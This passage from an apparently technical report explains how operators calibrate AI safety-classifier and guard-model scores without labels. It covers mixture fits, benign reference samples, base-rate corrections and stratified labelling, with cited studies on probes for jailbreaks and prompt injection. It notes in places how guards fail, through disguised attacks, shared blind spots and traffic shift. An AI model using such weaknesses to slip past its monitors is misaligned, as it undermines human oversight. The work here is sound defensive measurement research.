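| 3 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The harmful column sums to 1.89 items out of five, so the new base rate is 38%. Averaging the scores gives a new mean of 5.17 with the harmful weights and 2.33 with the benign weights. The variance, which is the weighted average squared distance from these means, falls to 2.34. The map is now about $1.2s - 4.6$, steeper than before.

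Each iteration leaves the scores at least as probable under the model as they were before. In this example the fit converges to means of 2.5 and 7.0, a variance of 1.0 and a base rate of 20%. The item that scored 7 makes up almost the whole harmful group, although the only evidence that it is harmful is its distance from the other four.

### What the shape of the traffic reveals

Unlabelled scores can't separate the classes without assumptions about the shape of each class's score distribution. For example, all the traffic might be benign, with $f$ as the benign density. If the two classes are assumed to have Gaussian scores with the same variance, only one set of parameters produces a given $f$, apart from swapping which group is called harmful. The operator resolves this by calling the group with the higher mean harmful.

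The moments of the traffic show where the information comes from. Write $D$ for $m_1 - m_0$. The traffic has mean $m_0 + \pi D$ and variance $v + \pi(1-\pi)D^2$, and its third and fourth cumulants, which measure asymmetry and tail weight, are

$$\kappa_3 = \pi(1-\pi)(1-2\pi)\,D^3, \qquad \kappa_4 = \pi(1-\pi)\left(1-6\pi(1-\pi)\right)D^4$$

The third and fourth cumulants, $\kappa_3$ and $\kappa_4$, are both zero for a single Gaussian. When harm is rare, $\kappa_4/\kappa_3$ is close to the separation $D$, so the two cumulants give both $D$ and the base rate. The mean and variance of the traffic then give $m_0$ and $v$.

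The signal is very weak at low base rates. With class means three standard deviations apart and one harmful item in 10,000, the skewness of the traffic's scores is only 0.0027. Benign scores that were this skewed would give the same value with no harmful items present. An EM fit uses the whole distribution, not just its moments, but it can still mistake a heavy tail of benign scores for a small group of harmful items.

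### Two speaker-recognition datasets

In *Generative Modelling for Unsupervised Score Calibration* (2013), Brümmer and Garcia-Romero fitted this mixture to two sets of speaker-recognition scores. The first had about 7 million scores, 4% of them from same-speaker pairs, and the second had about 42 million, 0.07% of them from same-speaker pairs. They tested each fit on scores from separate, newer recordings, about 400,000 for the first set and 9 million for the second. The 42-million-score set appears to be the one that Brümmer and colleagues later used to compare linear and non-linear maps.

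For each of four base rates, they used the LLRs to decide whether each pair matched, then divided the resulting error rate by the error rate from always giving the more common answer. Lower is better, and 1 means the scores were no help.

| Fit | 0.1% matches | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 million scores, with labels | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 42 million scores, without labels | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
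| Best threshold in hindsight | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 7 million scores, with labels | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 7 million scores, without labels | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Labels from older recordings | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Best threshold in hindsight | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

The fits without labels did nearly as well as those with labels, and often did better on the smaller set. Brümmer and Garcia-Romero suspect that label errors made the labelled fit worse there. The row for older recordings comes from a labelled collection made at least a decade earlier, before large changes in telephony. At every base rate, fitting to unlabelled scores from the right period worked better than fitting to these older labelled scores. This is encouraging for an operator choosing between unlabelled traffic and an old benchmark.

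The fitted parameters were less accurate than the decisions. On the larger set, the mixture model estimated the share of matches at 0.056%, while the labels gave 0.066%. Brümmer and Garcia-Romero also calculated the uncertainty in each parameter and were surprised by how small it was. For the share of matches, it was about 0.7% of the estimate, but the estimate was 15% below the labelled share. Their calculation accounts for sampling noise and missing labels, but not for errors in the Gaussian model.

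The mixture also made the recogniser look much better than it was. Its two groups were 5.5 standard deviations apart, which implies an equal error rate of 0.3%, but the measured rate on those scores was 2.38%. The labelled fit also overstated performance, though by less, with a separation of 4.9 and an implied rate of 0.7%. Nearly all the scores came from different-speaker pairs, so those pairs effectively set the shared variance, and same-speaker scores were probably more spread out. An AUC from such a fit is therefore not a reliable measure of the classifier's accuracy.

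These errors also changed the likelihood ratios. At a score of 0 on the larger set, the labelled fit gives a ratio of 0.14 and the unlabelled fit gives 0.02. The two fits agree much better at higher scores, which helps explain why the unlabelled fit lost most when half the pairs were matches and very little when matches were rare.

EM can also stop at the wrong answer. When Brümmer and Garcia-Romero plotted the likelihood against the assumed share of matches, they found two peaks, one far higher than the other. If EM starts near the lower peak, it may stay there. Running it from several starting points and keeping the most probable result reduces that risk. They also caution against applying the method blindly to other data.

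### A second group after the matches were gone

Brümmer and Garcia-Romero tested how rare the matches could be by removing every score labelled as a same-speaker pair and refitting the mixture. The refitted mixture still had two groups and produced a usable map. On the larger set, the four costs were 0.32, 0.23, 0.15 and 0.10, slightly better than with the matches included. The second group held about 0.005% of the scores (some 2,100 of the 42 million). On the smaller set, it held 0.0014%, fewer than 100 scores.

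They tentatively suggest that the labels were wrong. Some volunteers had registered several times under different PINs, so pairs of recordings from the same person could be labelled "different speaker". Mislabelled matches should score like other matches, and the results on the larger set fit this: the second group's mean was 9.6, close to the 9.9 found with the matches included. The smaller set gives weaker support, because the mean moved from 45.9 to 72.3, about half a standard deviation. Nobody appears to have listened to the recordings in question.

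Speaker recognition tests whether two recordings come from the same person, and few things other than a match produce a very high score. In safety traffic, a second group of scores could come from real misuse, a red team's exercises, security researchers' questions or an application that sends thousands of nearly identical prompts. A two-component mixture will normally fit a second group to any of these, and its parameters don't show which one produced the group.

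In Morrison's example, suppose nothing in the traffic is harmful and the one item in 1,000 from the group scoring around 6 is a benign look-alike. With enough data, the fit still returns a base rate of 0.1% and the map $3s - 13.5$, which together give an item scoring 7 a 64% probability of harm when the correct probability is zero.

Disguised harm causes the opposite error, making a mixture fit underestimate the base rate. If a fifth of harmful items score exactly like benign ones, the fit assigns them to the benign group, and its estimate is only four fifths of the true base rate. A mixture fit therefore estimates the share of traffic that forms a separate high-scoring group.

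Better score models reduce one source of false groups. In *On the Distribution of Speaker Verification Scores*, Cumani replaces the Gaussians with a more flexible family of distributions and reports that the method works without labels even when matches are very rare. Cumani also stresses that such methods depend strongly on modelling both score distributions correctly. A more flexible benign distribution can account for a long tail, but it can't show whether a distinct cluster is harmful.

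### Comparing traffic with known benign items

A benign reference sample removes the need to guess the shape of the benign scores. Write $f_0$ for the density of benign scores and $f$ for the density of all traffic. Benign items contribute $(1-\pi)f_0(s)$ to the traffic at score $s$, and harmful items contribute the rest, so

$$P(H \mid s) = 1 - \frac{(1-\pi)\,f_0(s)}{f(s)}$$

The formula doesn't assume a shape for the harmful distribution or require risk to rise with the score. In practice, the operator divides the scores into bins and replaces each density with the fraction of that sample's scores that fall in the bin.

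Suppose a bin near the top of the scale holds 0.02% of the benign sample and 0.03% of all traffic. In a million items of traffic, that is 300 items where benign traffic alone would supply about 200. The other 100 must be harmful, so an item in the bin has a probability of harm of about one third. At a base rate of one in 1,000, the formula gives

$$1 - 0.999 \times \frac{0.02}{0.03} = 33.4\%$$

The exact base rate hardly matters, because the size of the excess already indicates how much harm the bin contains. Setting the base rate to zero gives a probability of 33.3%, and setting it to 1% gives 34%. This is a large advantage over the maps fitted to an assumed base rate and AUC.

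However, the method needs a lot of data. The standard error of the one-third estimate is about 6 percentage points with a million items in each sample, and 19 points with 100,000. At lower scores the two densities are almost equal, so the operator has to measure a tiny difference between them. Detecting a 1% probability of harm at two standard errors takes about 80,000 items from each sample in a single score bin.

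More data doesn't help if the reference sample is unrepresentative, because the formula counts any kind of traffic missing from the sample as harmful. Suppose the sample leaves out security researchers, and with them included the bin would hold 0.03% of benign items. The whole excess would then be benign, and the correct probability would be zero.

Harmful items in the reference cause the opposite problem, by making harm look normal. An operator might use traffic from vetted customers without being certain that none of them misuse the model. Medical laboratories face the same problem when they look for people who have never had a common infection. In *Analysis of Diagnostics (Part II)*, Patrone, Binder and colleagues (2024) study what can be learned from two such impure populations with different base rates. Simple algebra recovers the two class densities if both base rates are known, but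 the score distributions alone aren't enough to determine both the densities and the base rates.

Patrone and colleagues assume that some results occur only in positive samples and others only in negative ones. Let the base rates in two samples of traffic be $\alpha_l$ and $\alpha_h$, with $\alpha_h$ the higher. At scores that only harmful items receive, the density in the high-rate sample divided by the density in the low-rate sample is $\alpha_h/\alpha_l$. At scores that only benign items receive, it is $(1-\alpha_h)/(1-\alpha_l)$. If these ratios were 20 and 0.99, the base rates would be 0.05% and 1.05%. Changing the second ratio to 0.98 would double both base rates, so the operator would have to measure that ratio very precisely. Patrone and colleagues illustrate their method on synthetic data and a coronavirus antibody test. Safety scores may violate both parts of the assumption, since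 benign look-alikes can score at the top of the scale and disguised attacks at the bottom.

### The same formula in multiple testing

Statisticians use the benign-reference formula when they run thousands of hypothesis tests at once. In the two-groups model, each test is either null, meaning there is no real effect, or non-null. Null tests correspond to benign items, and their p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $f_0 = 1$. The probability that a test is null given its p-value, called the local false discovery rate, is the share of null tests divided by the density of all p-values at that value.

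Wadekar and Soloff (2026), in *Calibration without labels in multiple testing*, turn this into a calibration method. They sort the $m$ p-values, measure the gap between each one and the next lower one, and multiply that gap by $m$ and by the estimated share of nulls to get a "pseudo-label". Suppose 90% of 1,000 tests are null and p-values near 0.001 lie about 0.0001 apart. The pseudo-label there is 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.09. A stretch that would contain 0.09 null tests on average contains one test, so that test has about a 9% probability of being null.

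Any single gap is very noisy, but on average the pseudo-labels approach the right probability as the number of tests grows. Wadekar and Soloff therefore use them in place of true labels in isotonic regression and calibration plots. They applied the method to about 27,000 results from psychology and neuroscience journals. The q-value, a common measure of the risk of a false discovery, was severely miscalibrated as a probability, while their map was close to the diagonal of the calibration plot on held-out results. This test also relied on pseudo-labels, because nobody knows which published effects are real.

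They also prove a limit on the error. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Their map's expected score exceeds that of the best non-decreasing map by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{6.28}{m}} + 2 \times (\text{average error in the share of nulls})$$

This guarantee holds even if the true probability doesn't always rise with the p-value, but it is weak for rare harm. With a million items, the bound's first term is 0.0025. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a constant prediction of 0.01% has a Brier score of only 0.0001, and the first term falls below that only after about 630 million items. Actual errors may be much smaller than the bound.

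An operator could apply the method by converting each score to a p-value, the share of benign reference items that score at least as high. The theory requires these p-values to be uniform among benign items. In hypothesis testing, this follows from the design of the test, but a safety classifier's p-values are roughly uniform only if the reference sample matches benign traffic. A sample of 10,000 also can't distinguish p-values much below one in 10,000.

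### Thresholds from benign items alone

An operator with only a benign sample, and no traffic to compare it with, can still set a threshold by picking the score that, say, 1% of benign items exceed. This requires no base rate, harmful examples or calibration map, and the same items are flagged even if some increasing function has distorted the scores.

Alfano and colleagues set the thresholds for their cyber-misuse probe this way, using the raw logits. They first chose one reference threshold for users' requests and another for the model's actions and replies, because benign scores differ between the two. They subtracted the relevant threshold from each chunk's score and took the largest difference in a conversation as its overall score. Finally, they moved both thresholds by the same amount until at most 1% or 5% of 3,846 benign validation conversations crossed them.

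With a target of 5%, the probe flagged 5.44% of benign conversations in the test set, but the rate depended heavily on where the conversations came from.

| Benign conversations | Flagged at the 5% setting |
|---|---|
| SWE-chat, coding sessions with real users | 0.56% |
| Synthetic red-teaming campaign | 2.48% |
| Deployment data | 6.93% |
| Handshake, a data vendor | 9.64% |
| Gray Swan, a red-teaming company | 19.30% |

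The Gray Swan figure is uncertain, with a standard error of nearly 9 points, but the differences between the larger sources are much too large to be noise. Such differences make the benign-reference formula wrong when the reference doesn't match the traffic. If an operator used SWE-chat as the benign sample for traffic that resembled the benign deployment data and contained no harm, the formula would give flagged conversations a 92% probability of harm (1 − 0.56/6.93).

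The threshold doesn't give a probability of harm, because benign items don't show how many harmful ones would cross it. But the share of benign items flagged, combined with a base rate, gives an upper limit on the probability that a flagged item is harmful. If a threshold flags 1% of benign items and one item in 10,000 is harmful, at most 1% of flagged items are harmful, even if the classifier catches every harmful item. Harm that rare requires a much stricter threshold, and a sample of 3,846 is too small to set one.

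### Several classifiers on the same items

A second classifier can supply some of the missing information. Suppose two classifiers each flag 1% of benign items. If their false alarms are independent, only 0.01% of benign items will be flagged by both. If they both flag the same 0.05% of traffic, about four fifths of those items must be harmful.

This conclusion depends almost entirely on independence. Suppose instead that when one guard wrongly flags an item, the other also flags it 5% of the time. Benign items alone would then produce joint flags on 0.05% of traffic, so it may be that none of the jointly flagged items are harmful. The correlation between the two guards' false alarms would be only 0.04.

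Combining two classifiers' scores can overstate the probability of harm if the classifiers are not independent within each class. If they are independent, the operator can add their log-likelihood ratios (LLRs), so two likelihood ratios of 100 combine to 10,000. At a base rate of one in 10,000, this raises the probability of harm from 1% with one classifier to 50% with both. But if the second classifier only repeats the first, the combined likelihood ratio is still 100 and the correct probability is still 1%.

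*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) models all the classifiers' scores jointly, which avoids assuming independence. It fits a mixture by EM, using a smoothed histogram for each class instead of a Gaussian. A few labelled items keep their true labels throughout, and the rest start with labels drawn at random according to the classifiers' average score. The method is designed to estimate accuracy, ECE and AUC, but the fit also gives each item a probability of belonging to each class.

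One test used online comments, 11% of them toxic, and seven toxicity classifiers built on the same small language model. Each fit used 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled comments. The table gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 labels alone | 5.95 | 5.85 | 6.71 |
| Truncated Gaussian mixture, one classifier | 11.26 | 11.23 | 12.38 |
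| Smoothed mixture, one classifier | 6.71 | 5.67 | 6.05 |
| Smoothed mixture, seven classifiers | 2.34 | 2.35 | 3.34 |

The second row reports the closest published test of a Gaussian-style mixture on content moderation scores, where the mixture did worse than ignoring the unlabelled comments. The test used only 1,000 unlabelled comments, so it isn't a fair comparison with the speaker-recognition fits, but it suggests that their success may not carry over to other kinds of scores. With one classifier, the smoothed mixture did no better than the labels on accuracy, but with seven it did clearly better on all three measures. The error in ECE fell from 4.6 points with two classifiers to 3.0 with three and 2.3 with seven.

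Averaged over five tasks, the joint method estimated expected calibration error (ECE) about as accurately as 539 labels would have. The benefit was smaller on toxicity, where 100 labels alone gave about as accurate an estimate as the joint method.

Dependence between the classifiers may be one reason. The toxicity classifiers' scores had an average correlation of 0.81, although some of that comes from the classifiers agreeing on correct answers. The joint method overestimated the AUC of all seven by 2 to 5 points, and the Dawid–Skene method, which assumes independent errors, overestimated them by 5 to 9. Shared mistakes would produce such overestimates, because a fit with few labels can count agreement between classifiers as evidence that they are right. Modelling the scores jointly seems to reduce this problem but not remove it.

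Shanmugam and colleagues find that, in theory, a classifier that duplicates another makes the estimates worse, because it adds a dimension to the model without separating the classes any further. Even partial dependence removes most of the benefit of a second classifier. Under the equal-variance Gaussian model, two independent classifiers, each with an AUC of 0.95, have a combined AUC of 0.99. If their scores have a correlation of 0.8 within each class, the combined AUC is only 0.96. Guards that share a base model or training data, or that miss the same jailbreak, are unlikely to be close to independent.

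Positive cases were also far more common in the tests than in most safety traffic. They made up 3% to 45% of items in the five tasks, and every labelled sample contained at least one. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 unlabelled items would contain no harmful items about 90% of the time, and adding more classifiers would not change that.

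## Checking the assumptions in deployment and adding a few labels

Most label-free maps start from a base rate, an AUC or both. The AUC usually comes from the developer's own tests, and the base rate often comes from counting what another imperfect classifier flagged. Either number can be wrong for a particular operator's traffic, and when harm is rare, a small measurement error can make the probabilities several times too high or too low.

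### Where the base rate comes from

Counting flags gives the wrong base rate, because a classifier misses some harmful items and flags some benign ones. If it flags a share $r$ of harmful items and a share $f$ of benign ones, the share of all traffic it flags is

$$p = r\pi + f(1-\pi), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{p-f}{r-f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It works well when the condition is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used it to estimate how many of the "skills" that extend AI agents have security flaws. The classifier flagged 26.1% of skills. In a labelled sample of 200, it flagged 52 of the 63 vulnerable skills and 8 of the other 137. The corrected share is 26.5%, almost the same as the raw one, because the missed vulnerable skills and the false alarms nearly cancel.

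False positives and missed harmful items don't cancel out when harm is rare, and a small error in the measured false-positive rate can greatly distort the corrected estimate. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of harmful items and flags 0.1% of benign ones, and one item in 10,000 is harmful. In a million items, it flags 80 harmful ones and about 1,000 benign ones. That is 0.108% of traffic, from which the formula recovers the true base rate of 0.01%. But if the operator measured the false-positive rate as 0.09%, the estimate would more than double, to 0.0225%. With a measured rate of 0.11%, the estimate would be negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the same correction to a count of similar peer-review comments, sets negative estimates to zero. Here that would mean reporting no harm in a stream with 100 harmful items per million.

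Estimating the false-positive rate $f$ from $n$ known benign items adds a standard error of about $\sqrt{f/n}\,/\,r$ to the base-rate estimate, where $r$ is the fraction of harmful items caught. Reducing this error to a fifth of the base rate in this example takes about 3.9 million benign items. A stricter threshold that caught 30% of harmful items and flagged only 0.001% of benign ones would need about 280,000.

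*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest deals with this problem. A language model labels a sample of content every day, and the company uses the labels to estimate the share of views that went to policy-violating content. If the true share is 0.1%, a labeller with a 0.1% false-positive rate and 90% recall produces an estimate that is 90% too high. If the true share is 0.01%, the estimate is almost 11 times the true share. Missed violations matter much less, since missing half of them can at worst halve the estimate. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to avoid false positives and spends most of its validation effort on benign items.

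Even so, no labeller is likely to be accurate enough to measure harm that occurs in one in 10,000 items. In one policy area, the language models that Dobi and colleagues tested had false-positive rates from 2.7 percentage points below a single human reviewer's to 4.5 points above. Their expert-labelled test sets probably contain many borderline items, which may widen this range, but seven points is 700 times a base rate of 0.01%.

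*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which looks for pregnant women in police crash reports, avoids the problem by applying the correction only within a preselected group of reports, where positive cases are about a thousand times as common. An operator could do the same with high-scoring items, but the resulting rate would apply only to those items and would leave out harmful ones that the classifier scored low.

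The two error rates are estimates, so the result should include their uncertainty. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) draws them from probability distributions, so that finding no errors in a small sample isn't treated as an error rate of zero. In one comparison, the correction reduced the difference between two test conditions from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

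A single threshold also discards most of the information in the scores. Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, divide the scores into bins and use a labelled validation set and the unlabelled scores to estimate the base rate together with the fraction of each class that falls in each bin. The fit also gives the probability that an item in a given bin is positive. The method assumes that each class has the same score distribution in the labelled and unlabelled sets. The tests on antibody data and reviews used 250 labels, about half of them positive.

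#### The circular route

An operator can estimate the base rate from the classifier's own scores if they are calibrated, but an operator who knows they are calibrated doesn't need a new map from scores to probabilities. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, rely on calibrated scores to estimate precision and recall without labels. They treat each score as the probability that the item is positive, so the scores of the flagged items add up to the expected number of correct flags.

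Quasi moment matching is circular if the operator takes both targets from the raw scores, using their average as the base rate and their implied AUC as the AUC. The raw scores already match these targets, so the solver returns a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, and the map leaves the scores unchanged, however wrong they are.

The base rate has to come from a separate source, such as human reviewers or a slower labeller that reads the whole conversation. Pinterest keeps its labeller independent of the enforcement models, whose scores only help choose which items to label. User reports are a weak substitute. Dobi and colleagues found that they correlate only weakly with measured prevalence, and some users don't report content they were looking for. If a monitor never flags anything, its flag rate can't be corrected into an estimate of the true rate, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) points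 out in a study of automated judges.

### Whether the AUC carries over

A change in the base rate alone does not affect the AUC, and Tasche derives a test from this. The operator adjusts the developer's probabilities to the new base rate, applies them to the new traffic and computes the implied AUC. If it differs from the AUC on the developer's data, as it did in the example with 17 rating grades, more than the base rate has changed. If the two agree, that is weaker evidence that only the base rate has changed, because harmful items can change without much effect on the overall distribution of scores.

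Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much a safety classifier's AUC depends on where the test items come from. Fomin trained linear probes on 18 public datasets, with about 105,000 items, to detect jailbreaks, harmful requests and instructions hidden in data that an AI agent reads. When training and test items came from the same datasets, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996. When each dataset was tested with a probe trained on all the others, the pooled AUC was 0.912. Across four language models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

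Under the equal-variance Gaussian model, the median harmful item has a likelihood ratio of about 1,100 at an AUC of 0.996 and about 6 at 0.912. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the lower AUC reduces that item's probability of harm from 10% to 0.06%.

Pooling may account for part of the drop, since a different probe scored each dataset and their scores need not share a scale. But the probes' error rates at a fixed threshold of 0.5 also varied widely:

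| Dataset left out of training | Kind of item | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Attacks on AI agents | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 90.8% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 42.8% |
| Enron | Benign emails | 17.4% |
| OpenOrca | Benign prompts | 2.0% |
| Dolly | Benign questions | 0.4% |

A flag would have a likelihood ratio of about 230 if traffic looked like AdvBench and Dolly, but 2.5 if it looked like HarmBench and Enron. A developer who tests only on easy benign questions like Dolly's will therefore publish an AUC that is too high for an operator whose users paste in business emails. Testing on deliberately confusing safe prompts, such as those in XSTest, makes the published AUC too low instead.

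The results also depended on the model. The probe that detected 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks ran on Llama-3.1-8B, while a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none of them. Fomin suspects that the probes partly learn to recognise datasets. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so the source often determined the label. Seven standard remedies failed to close the gap.

Harmful test prompts from public collections can mislead in the same way. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that guard models were between 6.5 and 57.2 percentage points less accurate on newly written prompts than on public ones.

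Real users also adapt to the classifier, which Fomin's test doesn't cover. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, followed a commercial guard model from the Chinese company Sangfor from April to June 2026. They collected prompts from live traffic for six kinds of threat that the guard had handled badly, and reported both error rates for two of them. On requests for help with gambling, the guard caught 42.6% of harmful prompts and flagged 17.8% of benign ones. On prompts framed as role-play, it caught 97.4% of harmful prompts but flagged 66.9% of benign ones. A flag therefore had a likelihood ratio of 2.4 for gambling and 1.5 for role-play, which is weak evidence of harm.

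These are worst cases, because Sangfor chose threats that had caused trouble. But general benchmarks barely revealed them. After six rounds of retraining, the guard's F1 on one kind of misinformation rose from 22% to 99%, while its F1 on each of six public benchmarks changed by about three points or less. Sangfor's automated system can retrain the guard for a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, and each new version may need a new calibration map.

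### Checks that need no harmful examples

An operator can check whether the map's likelihood ratios average 1 over a sample of known benign items, as they must if the map is correct. The operator can also check whether the posterior probabilities over unlabelled traffic average to the base rate, given an independent estimate of that rate.

The first check needs a large sample because a few high-scoring benign items contribute much of the average. Under the equal-variance Gaussian model, the variance of the likelihood ratio over benign items is

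$$e^{d'^2} - 1$$

At an AUC of 0.95, $d'$ is 2.326 and the variance is about 223, so the standard deviation is 14.9. The standard error of the average is 0.15 over 10,000 benign items and 0.015 over a million. The check gets weaker as the classifier gets better. With a million items, the standard error rises to 0.07 at an AUC of 0.98 and 0.22 at 0.99.

The check can detect a map with the wrong slope. For the same classifier, multiplying every correct LLR by 0.8 lowers the average to 0.65, which is easy to detect with a sample of 10,000. Multiplying every LLR by 1.2 raises the average to 1.9, but detecting this reliably takes closer to a million items because the exaggerated ratios are much noisier.

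A map's likelihood ratios can average 1 over benign items even if the map is wrong. Let $g(s)$ be the likelihood ratio that the map gives to score $s$, and let $f_0$ be the density of benign scores. If $g$ averages 1 over benign items, then $g(s)f_0(s)$ integrates to 1 and is a valid density. The map would be exactly right if harmful scores followed that density, but a benign sample contains no information about whether they do.

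Tasche's ROC-based formula passes the check that likelihood ratios average 1 on benign scores, whatever AUC the operator assumes. It always turns benign scores into normally distributed LLRs with mean $-c^2/2$ and variance $c^2$, where $c$ depends on the assumed AUC, and this makes the average 1 for any $c$. The maps for assumed AUCs of 0.90 and 0.98 both pass, although they converted the same high score to probabilities of 4% and 26% respectively.

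The second check has the same limitation. A map that gives every item the base rate passes it, and so does any map from quasi moment matching, because the solver forces the average to be correct. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) refers to a hierarchy of calibration by Van Calster and colleagues in which a correct average is the lowest level. The check is more useful for a map that the operator did not fit to the base rate, such as one from the developer.

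Combining the benign sample with the traffic gives a stricter check. If a range of scores contains a share $b$ of benign items and the map gives it a likelihood ratio of $g$, it should contain a share $b(1-\pi+\pi g)$ of all traffic. Suppose a range holds 0.02% of benign items, the map gives it a ratio of 500, and one item in 1,000 is harmful. The range should hold about 0.03% of traffic. If it holds only 0.02%, the map's ratio for that range is too high. This check rearranges the benign-reference formula, so it also fails if the benign sample doesn't match the benign traffic.

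### What 200 labels add

A random sample of 200 items is almost useless when one item in 10,000 is harmful, because it has only a 2% chance of containing a harmful item. The operator can do much better by labelling mostly high-scoring items and recording how many items each label represents.

Suppose a day's traffic is a million items. The operator ranks them by score, then labels 100 random items from the top 1,000 and 100 from the next 9,000.

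| Band | Items | Labelled | Harmful | Estimated probability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 30 | 30% | 21% to 40% |
| Next 9,000 | 9,000 | 100 | 3 | 3% | 0.6% to 8.5% |

This is already a rough calibration map for the top 1% of traffic, and it requires no AUC, base rate or assumption about the shape of the scores.

Combining the bands requires a correction for the sampling rates. Of the 200 labelled items, 16.5% were harmful, but this isn't the share in the top 10,000, because each label in the upper band stands for 10 items and each label in the lower band stands for 90. With $N_k$ items in band $k$, $n_k$ labels and a harmful share $\hat p_k$ among them, the estimated number of harmful items and its variance are

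$$\hat T = \sum_k N_k\,\hat p_k, \qquad \text{Var}(\hat T) \approx \sum_k N_k^2\,\frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{n_k}$$

The estimate is 1,000 × 0.30 + 9,000 × 0.03 = 570 harmful items. The standard errors of the two parts are 46 and 154, which combine to 160, so the 95% interval runs from about 260 to 880. Between 2.6% and 8.8% of the top 10,000 items are harmful. Most of the uncertainty comes from the three harmful items in the lower band. (With so few, the interval is itself only approximate.)

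The correction is needed for totals and averages but not for the probability at a particular score, because choosing items by their scores doesn't change what share of the items at each score is harmful. An operator can therefore fit Platt scaling to the 200 labels without weights, as long as the log odds are a linear function of the score in that region.

Labelling mistakes also matter more in the lower band. If reviewers wrongly label 1% of benign items as harmful, about one of the three items labelled harmful there is probably a mistake. Dobi and colleagues found that a majority vote of three human reviewers raised F1 by about three points over a single review, so having several people check the positives in that band may be worthwhile.

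The 200 labels give no information about the other 990,000 items. If the operator labelled 40 of those items and found none harmful, as many as 7% of the 990,000, or about 71,000 items, could still be harmful. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 are harmful, the operator would have to label about 30,000 and find none harmful. Labels on high scores therefore give a lower limit on the base rate but barely limit how high it could be.

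#### How to spread the labels

Researchers have measured the benefit of using scores to choose which items to label in several settings. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested a classifier that finds the few paragraphs about wages in notes of meetings with firms. Taking 60 paragraphs from each tenth of the score range and reweighting them gave a recall estimate with a standard deviation of 0.014, compared with 0.034 for random sampling.

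Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, also favour the more informative items within each band when estimating classifiers' error rates. On a set of handwritten digits where the classifier was wrong 1% of the time, random sampling would have needed about nine times as many labels to match the precision they achieved with 100. The gain was much smaller on other datasets, and on one of them choosing items by score without bands worked better.

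Sampling too heavily from high scores makes the estimate less precise. In simulations by Dobi and colleagues, a moderate preference for high scores narrowed the interval by 46%. With an extreme preference, 20% of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the moderate one. Violations with low scores had so little chance of selection that finding one added a very large weight to the estimate. When the team made the scores less accurate, the intervals widened by up to 63% but the estimates stayed unbiased, so this kind of sampling works even before the operator has calibrated the scores.

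The highest-scoring bands also need to be narrow. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) splits items into equal-sized groups by a judge's confidence. With a million items and ten groups, the top group would contain 100,000 items, and a few hundred harmful ones would be hard to find among them.

Pinterest reuses a map fitted in this way. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) divides scores into buckets, estimates the share of positives in each from the company's daily labelled sample, and applies those shares to about 100 product experiments a day. In about 300 audits, the 95% interval contained a separate language-model estimate 92% of the time, which is good agreement given that the separate estimate has errors of its own. But the reported prevalences are between about 1% and 4%, far above the rates of most serious misuse. Any mistakes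 by the labelling model also affect both estimates.

#### A few labels in a latent-class model

Labels can also constrain a model that learns mainly from unlabelled items. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven open models to judge, ten times per answer, whether answers to reasoning questions were correct. They fitted a latent-class model, which works like the mixture model fitted to unlabelled scores and estimates both the share of correct answers and the judge's error rates.

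A comparison of fits with and without labels on 10% of the items covered 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. In the 35 where the judge accepted correct answers more often than incorrect ones, the labels cut the average error in the estimated share from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points. In the other seven, they cut it from 27.3 to 4.0 points.

The conditions were very favourable. Zhang and Martinez chose the labelled items so that the share of correct answers among them was close to the share in the whole sample. An operator could do this only by already knowing the share in the whole sample. They acknowledge that this overstates the benefit. Each dataset had only 100 or 150 items, so labelling 10% meant 10 to 15 labels. Between 24% and 49% of the answers were correct, a far larger share than harmful items make up in most traffic.

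The labels also didn't help the model distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. In the 35 better cases, the AUC on unlabelled items fell from 0.81 to 0.75. With so few labels, the model sometimes reversed the ranking, placing incorrect answers above correct ones. An operator who wants a probability for each item therefore gains much less from this approach than one who wants only the base rate.

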